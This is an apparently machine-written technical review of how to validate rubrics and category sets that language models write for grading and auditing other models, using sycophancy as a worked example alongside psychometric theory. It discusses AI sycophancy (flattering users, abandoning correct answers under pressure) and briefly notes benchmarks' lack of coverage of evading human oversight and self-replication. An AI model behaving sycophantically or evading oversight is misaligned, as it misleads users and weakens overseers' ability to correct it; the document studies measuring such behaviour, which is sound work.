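# Validating the categories AI systems propose for describing and auditing other AI systems

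## AI-written evaluation categories and what it means for them to be valid

People usually start from a list when they evaluate how well a language model answers questions or how it behaves. The list may be a rubric (a set of requirements that an answer should meet), a taxonomy of failures, a set of character traits or a plan of things to test. The term *category set* covers all of these. Language models now write many category sets, which researchers and developers use to grade, train and audit other language models. This raises the question of how to tell whether the content of a test is any good, which researchers in psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, have studied since the 1950s.

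*From Refuse to Richness* (2026), for example, studies how to train models to give long factual answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash write a list of key points for each question. Every point has a short label, a description and a mark showing whether a good answer must include it. Other models then train on the questions, and their reward depends on these lists. Before adopting this method, the researchers tested it on 75 questions and found that the lists covered what a varied group of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, put in their answers.

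The pilot compared model-written lists with model-written answers, so a point that all the models overlooked would be missing from both. Model-written lists look less complete when compared with those of human experts. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, took 1,500 tasks for which experts had already written criteria, had a model called GLM-4.7-Flash write its own, and measured how many of the experts' criteria appeared in the model's list. The share was 52% according to one judging model and 42% according to another. Building the rubric as a tree, from broad dimensions down to single requirements, raised these figures only to 57% and 44%. The figures don't show whether the missing criteria matter or whether the experts' own lists were complete.

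### Where models write the categories

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes automatic generation as the predominant practice but gives no count. The main reason is cost. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. A model can draft a new rubric for every question at the moment of grading, as some systems in the survey do.

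In training, the rubric becomes a reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the simplest version. A rubric has *m* criteria, each a single checkable requirement. A second model reads the answer and returns 1 for each criterion that the answer meets and 0 for each that it fails. The reward is the fraction of criteria met:

*s* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₘ) / *m*

An answer that meets six of eight equally weighted criteria earns a reward of 0.75. If none of the criteria concerns invented sources, an answer full of them can earn the same reward, which does nothing to discourage them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the more general form, in which each criterion has its own weight. It treats the model that generates the rubric and the model that applies it as separate components, and points out that a system with a new rubric for every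 question depends on the reliability of both. Chen and colleagues describe EvoLM, in which a single model learns to write rubrics and answers at the same time.

Models also choose what to test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines evaluations of agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, and notes that language models often generate the tasks during the evaluation. Auditing agents, which invent scenarios and converse with the model under study, do even more of the design.

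### Four decisions in an evaluation

Every evaluation of this kind involves four decisions, and a language model can make any of them. The table illustrates them with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is the *construct* here, the attribute that the category set should capture.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Example for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
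| Scope | What the construct includes | Does praise for weak work count, or only agreement with false statements? |
| Categories | Which criteria or types of behaviour stand for it | "Keeps a correct answer when the user objects" |
| Cases | Which questions or scenarios to try | A user insists that a correct sum is wrong |
| Scoring | What mark each output gets | Did the model keep its answer in this conversation? |

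The *proposer* is the model or person that writes the categories, the *judge* applies them to outputs and assigns scores, and the *target* is the model under evaluation. Someone who asks a proposer for "a rubric for sycophancy" lets it decide what counts as sycophancy as well as which categories to use. This is easy to miss because the proposer returns a finished list, often without stating what it counted as sycophancy.

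Most research on "LLM as a judge", the use of language models to grade text, concerns only scoring. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a standard formula for this kind of grading. The judge receives the type of evaluation (grading one output at a time or comparing outputs), the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result, an explanation and feedback. Because the criteria and the item are inputs, someone has chosen the scope, categories and cases before the judge starts, and a study that varies only the judge cannot test those choices.

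Chehbouni and colleagues complain instead that researchers have mostly studied whether judges are consistent, and much less whether their scores mean what people take them to mean. Even consistency often goes unreported. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion does not describe the whole field.

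The decisions are not fully separate. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges frequently follow their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. When they do, they are partly deciding scope again. Existing benchmarks also often disagree about definitions. Separating the decisions still helps to locate faults, and faults at an early stage carry through to later ones. In Caban's rough model, an evaluation that loses 30% of the valid signal when it generates tasks, 20% when it simulates users and 25% at the judging stage keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it. Caban calls this a heuristic bound and adds that it is probably too generous when all the models come from one provider and share its biases.

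### The measurement ideas

We infer that a model is sycophantic from behavior, such as praising a poor essay, because we can't observe sycophancy directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to support such inferences while a committee of the American Psychological Association was trying to specify what test publishers should investigate. They defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume shows up in test performance. Constructs such as anxiety are hard to validate because no single outside measure gives the right answer, and the same is true of sycophancy and honesty in language models.

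*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result, for example when two judges who read the same conversation both call it sycophantic. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from the score, such as that models with high sycophancy scores flatter users and give in to them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) gives the classical formula for reliability, in which an observed score *X* is the sum of a stable part *T* and random error *E*, and reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*.

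The stable part of a score may not be the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose the scores of a group of models on a sycophancy rubric have a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from real differences in sycophancy, 4 from differences in answer length, and 2 from random error, all independent of each other. The length effect appears every time the models are scored, so it belongs to *T*. Reliability is then (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8, which looks respectable, but only 40% of the variance comes from sycophancy.

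In an experiment on 750 pairs of answers, Qian and colleagues chose among candidate criteria by how sharply each one separated strong answers from weak ones and how well judges agreed on it. The chosen criteria produced the least disagreement between judges of any method they tried, but 17.8% of them failed a check on whether they fitted the task. When the researchers removed ill-fitting candidates before selecting, they kept part of the gain in agreement, and the judges picked the better answer slightly more often.

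*Content validity* concerns whether criteria fit the task. *Content Validity in Psychological Assessment* (Haynes, Richard and Kubany, 1995) defines it as the degree to which an instrument's elements are relevant to and representative of the construct, for a particular purpose. In a sycophancy rubric, a criterion about spelling would be irrelevant, and nine criteria on flattery with only one on giving way under pressure would be unrepresentative if the two matter equally. Weighting can also make an instrument unrepresentative. Haynes and colleagues give the example of a panic attack questionnaire that has the same number of items for each facet but a scoring formula that lets one facet dominate the total. The elements include everything that can affect the data, such as instructions and the situations in which observation takes place. When a language model is evaluated, they include the judge's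 prompt and the test scenarios as well as the criteria.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, named two ways an assessment's content can go wrong. One is *construct underrepresentation*, which means that the assessment leaves out part of the construct. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had none. As a measure of regulatory risk, those benchmarks would therefore leave out a large part of the construct.

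*Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower scores, as when an honesty test fails honest answers because they are in the wrong format. It can also raise them. Caban reports that on one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that both threats operate in every assessment, so the useful question is how much of each there is. It also warns that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" described in American curriculum standards. Similarly, evaluators can't say whether warmth of tone contaminates a sycophancy score until they have written down what sycophancy includes.

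### Validity belongs to a use of the scores

In 1989 Messick combined the various kinds of validity into one concept. The central consequence, stated in the 1995 article, is that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores and of the actions people take on them, "not a property of the test". Messick deliberately defined a score broadly, as any summary of consistent behaviour. A person, group, situation or object could have a score, so a language model could too.

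A set of categories can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Haynes and colleagues give the example of a depression questionnaire whose content may suffice for brief screening but not for planning treatment. Similarly, suppose a model proposes eight types of sycophantic behaviour and misses a ninth. A researcher looking for odd conversations to read can use the list right away, though some leads will go unnoticed. A developer who wants to certify that a model is not sycophantic needs a list without such gaps, because the model may display the missing type.

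Peh and colleagues describe the modern way to explain this as a chain of inferences. The first link goes from a performance to a score, the second from that score to performance on all similar tasks, the third from there to behaviour in the real setting, and the last to a decision. The researcher looking for leads relies mostly on the first link, while certification depends on the whole chain. Caban's proposed standards for agreement between raters follow the same logic. On Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Caban asks for 0.67 in exploratory work and 0.80 where scores decide deployment or compliance.

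*Defining and distinguishing validity* rejects Messick's merger, arguing that what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified are incompatible concerns, and that using one word for both has damaged the concept of validity. The disagreement matters less in practice, because on either view a developer who has shown that a rubric measures sycophancy has to argue separately that its scores are a sound basis for releasing a model.

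### Does content validity count as validity?

Other critics object to the concept of content validity itself. In *The Meaning of Content Validity*, Fitzpatrick reviewed six ideas that test specialists had attached to the term and concluded that each was better seen as defining something else. The main argument is that validity concerns the interpretation of scores, so evidence for it has to come from studying scores, and a panel that reads a test's items has studied only the items. Messick had made a similar argument in 1975. Fitzpatrick proposed "content representativeness" as a more accurate name for what such panels establish.

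Another complaint is that the evidence is only opinion, because experts look at a list and say that it seems right. Messick wrote that such judgments cannot establish validity by themselves, and wanted evidence that people taking a test use the abilities it claims to sample. Fitzpatrick mentions the standard example of a mathematics test whose items are all sound mathematics but whose scores partly reflect reading ability and speed. A sycophancy rubric can fail in the same way if every criterion reads well but the judge in fact responds to tone.

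In 1998, Stephen Sireci divided content validity into four elements: how well the domain is defined, how fully the test represents it, how relevant each item is to it, and how sound the process of writing the test was. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, restate these elements and answer the critics. They see the logic of the objection but consider the dispute one of terminology. They keep the term because practitioners and lay people understand it, and because someone has to establish that a test's content represents its construct and suits its purpose, whatever that is called. Fitzpatrick would not deny this last point, and grants that an algebra test without trigonometry gives weaker support for claims about algebra as a whole.

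This reply answers the objection to the name better than the complaint about opinion. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten trained experts, which makes the opinion steadier but doesn't turn it into evidence about scores. Statistics on scores, however, can't reveal a missing criterion, because it has no scores to analyze. Haynes and colleagues point out that a system for observing couples' conversations might omit important features such as tone of voice and still show excellent agreement between observers, and even predict how the marriage turns out. A machine-written category set therefore needs to be checked against a definition, which can reveal such omissions, and tested with scores, which alone can show whether the categories work as they read.

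### The order of the checks

Caban argues that agreement statistics mean little until the tasks themselves have been checked, since raters can agree perfectly about the wrong tasks. For the same reason, checks on content come before checks on scores. Someone who only wants leads to follow up may reasonably stop partway down the list, but someone who wants to certify a model has to complete it.

1. Write a *domain plan*: state what the scores are for, define the construct, list its facets and give each a share of the score.
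2. Have one or more models generate candidate categories, and keep a record of the prompts and of what was thrown away.
3. Ask experts, separately from one another, whether each category belongs.
4. Search for facets of the construct that no category covers.
5. Compare the set with one that human experts wrote for the same purpose.
6. Look for vague wording, for categories that overlap and for weights that depart from the plan.
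7. Score real outputs, and check that the scores are reliable and follow the construct instead of something like length.
8. Where an AI auditor picks the cases, find out which situations it tries and which it never reaches.
9. Change which models act as proposer, judge and target, and see whether the results hold.

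## Defining what the categories must cover

A proposed set of categories tends to look complete to someone who has nothing to compare it with, because it's hard to notice what is missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group's diagram listed six kinds of fault and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus the same catch-all. Everyone estimated how many failures in a hundred belonged to each branch, and the instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything. For one of the shortened diagrams, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8% to account for the removed faults, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

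Estimating car faults differs from reviewing a rubric, but seeing a model's list also affects people who are drawing up their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) cites a study in which analysts anchored on a model's list of topics and produced different lists from analysts who had not seen it. The domain plan should therefore be written before anyone reads the proposal.

### From a concept to an instrument

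Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level scheme from political science that shows where such a plan fits. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word, including conflicting meanings. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things someone could observe. The *instrument* is whatever produces the scores, such as annotation guidelines, a classifier or a rubric with its judge. The *measurements* are the scores.

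Their example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, researchers choose particular groups, adopt a definition and list the linguistic patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They also state how to combine the patterns, in this case by adding up how many times each occurs. They decide who or what will do the counting only after these steps.

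The scheme separates disputes about the concept from disputes about the instrument. Someone with a disability may object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a dispute about the concept and requires no technical knowledge. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the instrument, where few people can dispute it. Asking a model for "a rubric for sycophancy" also skips the step of defining the concept.

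Many language model benchmarks lack a widely agreed definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Together, these figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers also found that 61.2% treated their subject as a composite of several abilities or behaviours, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these separately. The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

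Social scientists who use language models to label text also tend to leave their concepts undefined. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that the most common practice, in 13 papers covering 29 labelling tasks, was to only name the concept in a word or short phrase. Only three papers gave the model a detailed definition with rules for what to include and exclude.

### Writing a plan for sycophancy

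Defining a category starts with collecting its competing meanings, and sycophancy has many. To build a questionnaire, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) drew on research papers, blog posts and five online dictionaries. One popular definition is the tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Another line of work concerns "social sycophancy", which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes as excessive preservation of the user's self-image. The same paper lists a benchmark that tests whether models accept a false premise in a mathematical proof, and a study in which asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their classifications. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead proposes treating sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting along with the user and respecting the truth, and sorts cases by what the model aligns with,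 how it does so and how much harm results. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that results based on such different definitions are hard to compare.

The next step is to choose one definition and write it down. The literature doesn't settle the choice, so it should depend on what the scores are for. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for people who use language models as judges, warns against letting the judge's abilities determine the design. For instance, sycophancy shouldn't be defined as agreement with false statements just because such agreement is easy to score automatically.

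Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer wants to know whether an assistant can be trusted to give candid advice. The developer defines sycophancy as pleasing the user at the expense of candour or of the user's interests, and splits it into six facets:

1. agreeing with false claims
2. giving up a correct answer under pressure
3. inflated praise of the user's work
4. endorsing harmful plans
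5. matching opinions to the user's identity
6. silence about errors the user has not noticed

Each facet then needs a share of the score. Examiners call a plan that lists the facets and their shares a test blueprint. *Blueprinting of Assessment for the Lower Limb in Undergraduate Anatomy Curriculum* cites a four-stage guide that sets the weight of each category last, after the domains, the objectives and the format of the test. The shares could reflect how often each behaviour occurs or how much harm it does. The developer has no good evidence on either, so each facet gets one sixth of the score. The plan should give the reason for equal weights, because they are still a choice.

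Finally, the plan needs exclusions. Bean and colleagues recommend these particularly for contested concepts, where people may agree on what to exclude before they agree on a definition. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is a good example. It covers only agreement and praise, without claiming that these are the only forms of sycophancy. It counts agreement with a false claim only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for sycophancy. The developer adopts this rule and also excludes changing an answer because the user has offered a good argument, and friendliness that doesn't change the content of the answer.

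The developer then asks a model for categories, and it returns eight with equal weights: the first five facets plus "excessive compliments", "flattering language" and "warm tone". Someone who saw only this list might well approve it, since every item relates to sycophancy, but comparing it with the plan shows how the two differ.

| Part of the construct | Share in the plan | Proposed categories | Share in the proposal |
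|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false claims | 16.7% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Giving up a correct answer | 16.7% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Inflated praise | 16.7% | 3 | 37.5% |
| Endorsing harmful plans | 16.7% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Matching opinions to identity | 16.7% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Silence about unnoticed errors | 16.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Warm tone (excluded) | 0% | 1 | 12.5% |

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is warm and always overpraises, but is otherwise candid. Model B is curt, always abandons correct answers under pressure and never mentions an error that the user has missed. On the proposed categories, A shows four of the eight behaviours (50%) and B shows one (12.5%). On the plan, A shows one of six (16.7%) and B shows two (33.3%). Using the proposed categories, the developer, who wanted candid advice, would have wrongly picked B.

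The three praise categories are also hard to spot without a plan. In the car experiment in *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), people thought a cause was more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. A reader who sees three categories for praise may similarly conclude that praise deserves the extra weight.

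A plan helps only if people follow it. *Analysis of Physiology Theory Question Papers for Competency-Based Medical Education Implementation* mentions earlier reviews of medical examinations, which found that examiners in some specialties did not consistently follow existing blueprints.

### Testing the definition on people

The developer's definition may be too narrow. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tested an existing definition of *erasure* before anyone built an instrument from it. Erasure is roughly speech that disempowers social groups by playing down real differences, and so entrenches a harmful hierarchy. The definition came with 12 patterns, such as minimizing a group's past suffering or treating two groups as the same.

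The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants in all. Participants first described experiences that resembled a few examples, before hearing the word "erasure". They then proposed definitions, wrote their own examples and sorted a prepared set into erasure, other harm and no harm. They saw the researchers' definition only after these steps.

Much of what participants came up with fitted the definition of erasure, but the discussions showed that its boundaries were unclear. The definition listed several forms of exclusion as erasure. Participants thought that limiting an event to women was exclusion without erasure, but that adding that trans women should stop "invading" women's spaces made it erasure, because this denied that trans women were women. They also described the failure to credit a culture for what it created, such as when mahjong is repackaged for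 white customers as an original product. The 12 patterns largely missed this, and Nguyen and colleagues propose adding it to the taxonomy. Some participants also counted dismissive labels such as "anti-vaxxer" as erasure. The researchers left that as an open question, since such labels refer to a position rather than a marginalized group.

Another gap is that some categories can only be judged across several outputs. Participants discussed a system that gives every love story a heterosexual couple unless told otherwise. The pattern may be erasure even though no single story is, and a rubric that grades one output at a time can't detect it. The fifth facet of the sycophancy plan has the same difficulty, because an opinion looks tailored to the user's identity only when compared with the answer a different user received. The plan should therefore record that this facet needs matched conversations.

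The workshops also show the limits of asking people. Participants produced no examples for six of the 12 patterns, yet agreed that these were erasure once they saw them. That agreement is weak support, because the researchers noticed that people who were shown the definition tended to call it reasonable. They advise withholding the definition at first and later asking directly what is missing. The participants were also few and leaned politically liberal. Nobody has yet tested whether the revised definition gives better scores.

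### Letting a model draft the definition

Having a model write the plan as well could reduce the expense of workshops and literature reviews. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng et al., 2026) tested this with OpenAI's o3 on two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. One version used a single prompt to produce the definition, while the other had several copies of the model review literature, discuss the concept in the roles of different experts and revise a draft. For comparison, the researchers also took a definition of each concept from a published paper and rewrote it in the same format.

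One expert per concept spent about 15 hours rating the results from 1 to 5. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. For empathy, the single prompt scored 4, the more elaborate process 1 and the published definition 2. The model's main fault was inconsistency. In one draft, it defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics, then omitted some of them from the categories and added migration status, which was not in the definition. Both experts were co-authors of the paper, and the published definitions had not been written for this format, so the scores are weak evidence of whether models or people do better.

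In a second test, which matters more for validation, the researchers labelled the same texts under each definition and measured how well one set of labels predicted another, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). For empathy, labels from the two model-written definitions predicted each other with scores of 0.28 and 0.32, while comparisons with the published definition gave 0.12 to 0.17. Part of the gap arose because the published definition used rating scales, and for hate-based rhetoric the difference was much smaller. Still, the result suggests that if one model writes both the plan and the categories, the two may match because they share the same omissions. Agarwal and colleagues regard the drafts as a starting point for people to refine, and that seems right. A draft can be useful for collecting meanings, provided that a person makes the choices before seeing the proposed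 categories.

### Criteria drift

The most serious objection to defining the categories in advance is that people don't know what they want to measure until they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found this when they tested EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria and the user edits them and grades sample outputs. Nine practitioners used it on a task of extracting the names of well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. They changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. The researchers concluded that evaluation criteria cannot be settled completely before people have judged outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes tools that require criteria at the outset for the same reason.

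The drift took two forms. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant gave some outputs bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

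The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the criteria were adapting to the outputs. They compare the process to the way new court cases keep changing how judges apply a standard. Even if they are right, the two forms of drift should be treated differently. A new kind of failure is a good reason to extend a plan. Someone building a product may be sensible to relax a standard because the model often fails to meet it, but in an audit this means the model's own failures weaken the standard used to judge it.

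The objection therefore rules out a plan that nobody may change, but it does not support starting from the model's list, which is also fixed before anyone has seen the outputs. Wallach and colleagues themselves say that definitions often need several rounds of revision. The evaluator needs a way to learn from outputs without fitting the plan to the ones that happened to come up.

### Revising on one batch and testing on another

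Researchers who write codebooks, the instructions for labelling text, already hold back some material to test their revisions. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) makes all revisions using 80% of its material, the development set, and keeps the other 20% for a single test at the end. Repeated tuning inflates results on the development set, and comparing them with the final test shows by how much. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the original and revised codebooks on the same held-out documents and does not use the results for any revision.

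This example shows how the procedure could apply to sycophancy, using invented numbers. The developer's first draft of the plan has only five facets and leaves out silence about errors.

1. Collect 600 conversations from several models, hide the models' names, and set aside 120 at random.
2. Read the other 480 in batches of 60. Log every change to the plan with its reason, and apply the new wording to earlier batches too.
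3. Add a facet only when several conversations need it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) required at least two further cases in the same batch. Here, readers find several conversations in which the model polishes an essay and leaves a plain factual error in place, so silence becomes the sixth facet.
4. Accept a looser definition only if the purpose of the scores justifies it. The fact that many models fail the stricter one is not enough.
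5. Stop when a whole batch leads to no change, and freeze the plan.
6. Ask people who have not seen the plan to read the 120 held-out conversations and mark those where the model puts pleasing the user first. Check how many of these each version of the plan covers.

Suppose the readers mark 30 conversations. The first draft covers 24 of them (80%) and the revised plan covers 28 (93%). The revised plan covered 98% of the marked conversations in the development set, so some of its apparent success there probably came from tuning. The developer should also check the 90 conversations that readers did not mark, since a vague enough facet would cover everything. If the first draft wrongly includes three of these and the revised plan five, the revision covers four more marked conversations and adds only two errors.

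The gain rests on only four conversations. If the revision were as likely to lose a case as to gain one, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so a cautious developer would want a larger held-out set. The stopping rule can also miss rare behaviour. A type of sycophancy that occurs in 2% of conversations has a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of being absent from a batch of 60. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* therefore treats a batch without changes as a reason to stop revising, without claiming that the categories are complete.

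The developer can revise the plan again if the held-out test goes badly, if a proposed category reveals a facet that the plan lacks, or if a new model behaves in a way nobody foresaw. Each revision needs fresh conversations for its test. Scores from different versions of the plan are comparable only if someone rescores the old outputs.

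## Generating candidate categories with a model

Once the developer has a plan, they can ask a model for candidate categories, which will depend largely on the material the model works from. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by whether they are based on the task, on observed behaviour or on outside knowledge such as legal statutes. A model given only the task can describe failures that nobody has seen yet, but its categories tend to be general. Working from real outputs lets it pick up details that would be hard to predict, but gives it no evidence of behaviour missing from the sample.

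### Writing criteria from the task alone

The simplest method is to show the model a question and ask for a rubric. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) did this with questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. It told Qwen3-14B to act as a physician and write criteria with points, positive for what a good answer should do and negative for what it must avoid. It then scored each criterion's similarity to the closest one in the physicians' rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart in the model's rubrics, and the same share of the model's criteria had none in the physicians'. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. At 0.1, only 9% of the model's criteria lacked a counterpart.

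In one example, someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria cover what to do in particular emergencies, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. They also deduct points from answers that suggest manoeuvres people in labour can't perform on themselves. Most of the model's ten criteria are general points about urgency and transfer to a hospital.

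The model's rubric also has a scoring error. Five of its criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment", worth −2. The judge adds the points for every criterion an answer meets. These five total −17 and the other five +17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. Such errors may partly explain why answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians'.

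This method is useful for audits because the model can propose categories for behaviour that nobody has recorded. If asked about candid advice, it might suggest "helps the user hide a mistake from an employer" even if no assistant has done this. The list is still limited by how the model interprets the construct. In the earlier example, the developer received three categories for praise and none for silence about errors.

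### Borrowing human rubrics for similar tasks

Dhole and Agichtein's own method finds the 20 most similar questions that already have physicians' rubrics, then prompts the model with those questions and rubrics to write a new rubric. The share of physicians' criteria with no counterpart among the model's fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria with no counterpart among the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%.

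When a judge scored answers with the rubrics, the resulting ranking was also closer to the one from the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for randomly chosen questions raised it to 0.47, so about a third of the gain came just from seeing what physicians' rubrics look like.

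Retrieval also increased the share of criterion pairs that were too similar, from 12.6% to 17.0%. In the labour example, one criterion awards 10 points for advising an emergency transfer and another deducts 10 for failing to stress it, so the same behaviour counts twice.

Borrowed rubrics also carry over their authors' omissions, and a new construct may have no rubrics to borrow. Borrowing may also help less when the prompt's instructions are better. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) added experts' rubrics for other tasks in the same dataset to their prompt and saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks differed too much, or that their detailed instructions already covered what the examples could add.

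### Contrasting better and worse answers

A model can also work out criteria from the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, used this method to build a large collection of rubrics. For a single pair of answers, it has four steps:

1. The model lists the explicit requirements in the user's request, such as a length limit.
2. It reads a preferred and a rejected answer and notes every specific reason why the preferred one is better.
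3. It turns each reason into a general principle and drops anything that mentions a particular fact, name or topic.
4. It judges the same pair again using the finished rubric. The rubric survives only if the verdict matches the original preference.

The second step misses any fault that both answers share. If both polish a user's essay but leave a factual error in place, comparing them won't reveal that neither mentioned the error. The third step keeps the rubric from fitting only the two sample answers, but it also rules out criteria like the physicians' advice about the umbilical cord.

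The fourth step makes the rubric depend on the preference being right. If the raters preferred a flattering answer, a rubric that penalizes flattery is likely to fail the check. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues ranked the answers with reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is, instead of asking people. They acknowledge that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

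Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on these rubrics, and it averaged 70.1% on tests of picking the better answer. The same base model scored 57.7% when they prompted it, without training, to write a rubric and apply it. But they trained both the proposer and the judge, so the gain doesn't show how much the contrasts contributed.

### Clustering many conversations

Clustering methods start from a large collection of transcripts. In TnT-LLM, which Wan, Safavi and colleagues published in 2024, a model builds a taxonomy from summaries of texts, one batch at a time. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) adapts this procedure to conversations. Software groups similar summaries and fills each batch by taking one summary from each group in turn. The model writes a taxonomy from the first batch, then revises and scores it as more batches arrive. The process stops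 when the score has not improved for three rounds.

Drawing conversations from each group in turn helps include unusual ones, because a small group gets as many places in a batch as a large one. This works only if the unusual conversations have formed their own group. The stopping rule is weaker because it relies on the model's assessment of its own taxonomy. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) points out that the user can also control the number of categories. A low number pushes rare behaviour into broader ones.

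*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers, and a model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. The system recovered the right broad category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics.

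The opening question determines what kinds of categories can be found. A developer who asks about tasks will find "debugging code" but is unlikely to find flattery, however many conversations the study covers. To find types of sycophancy, the developer would have to ask something like "how did the assistant respond when the user was wrong?"

Clustering can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together to abuse the service.

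Clustering picks out common behaviours more readily than rare ones, however serious. Clio normally discards small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. At that threshold, the cluster for a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of conversations would be likely to survive only in a sample of about 17,000 or more. Anthropic turns the threshold off for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues still say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

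*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) applied these techniques to Claude's behaviour. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for interpretation more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values the assistant showed in each, such as "intellectual curiosity". This produced 3,307 values, which the researchers clustered into 266 groups, then 26, then five headings: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. They edited the names by hand.

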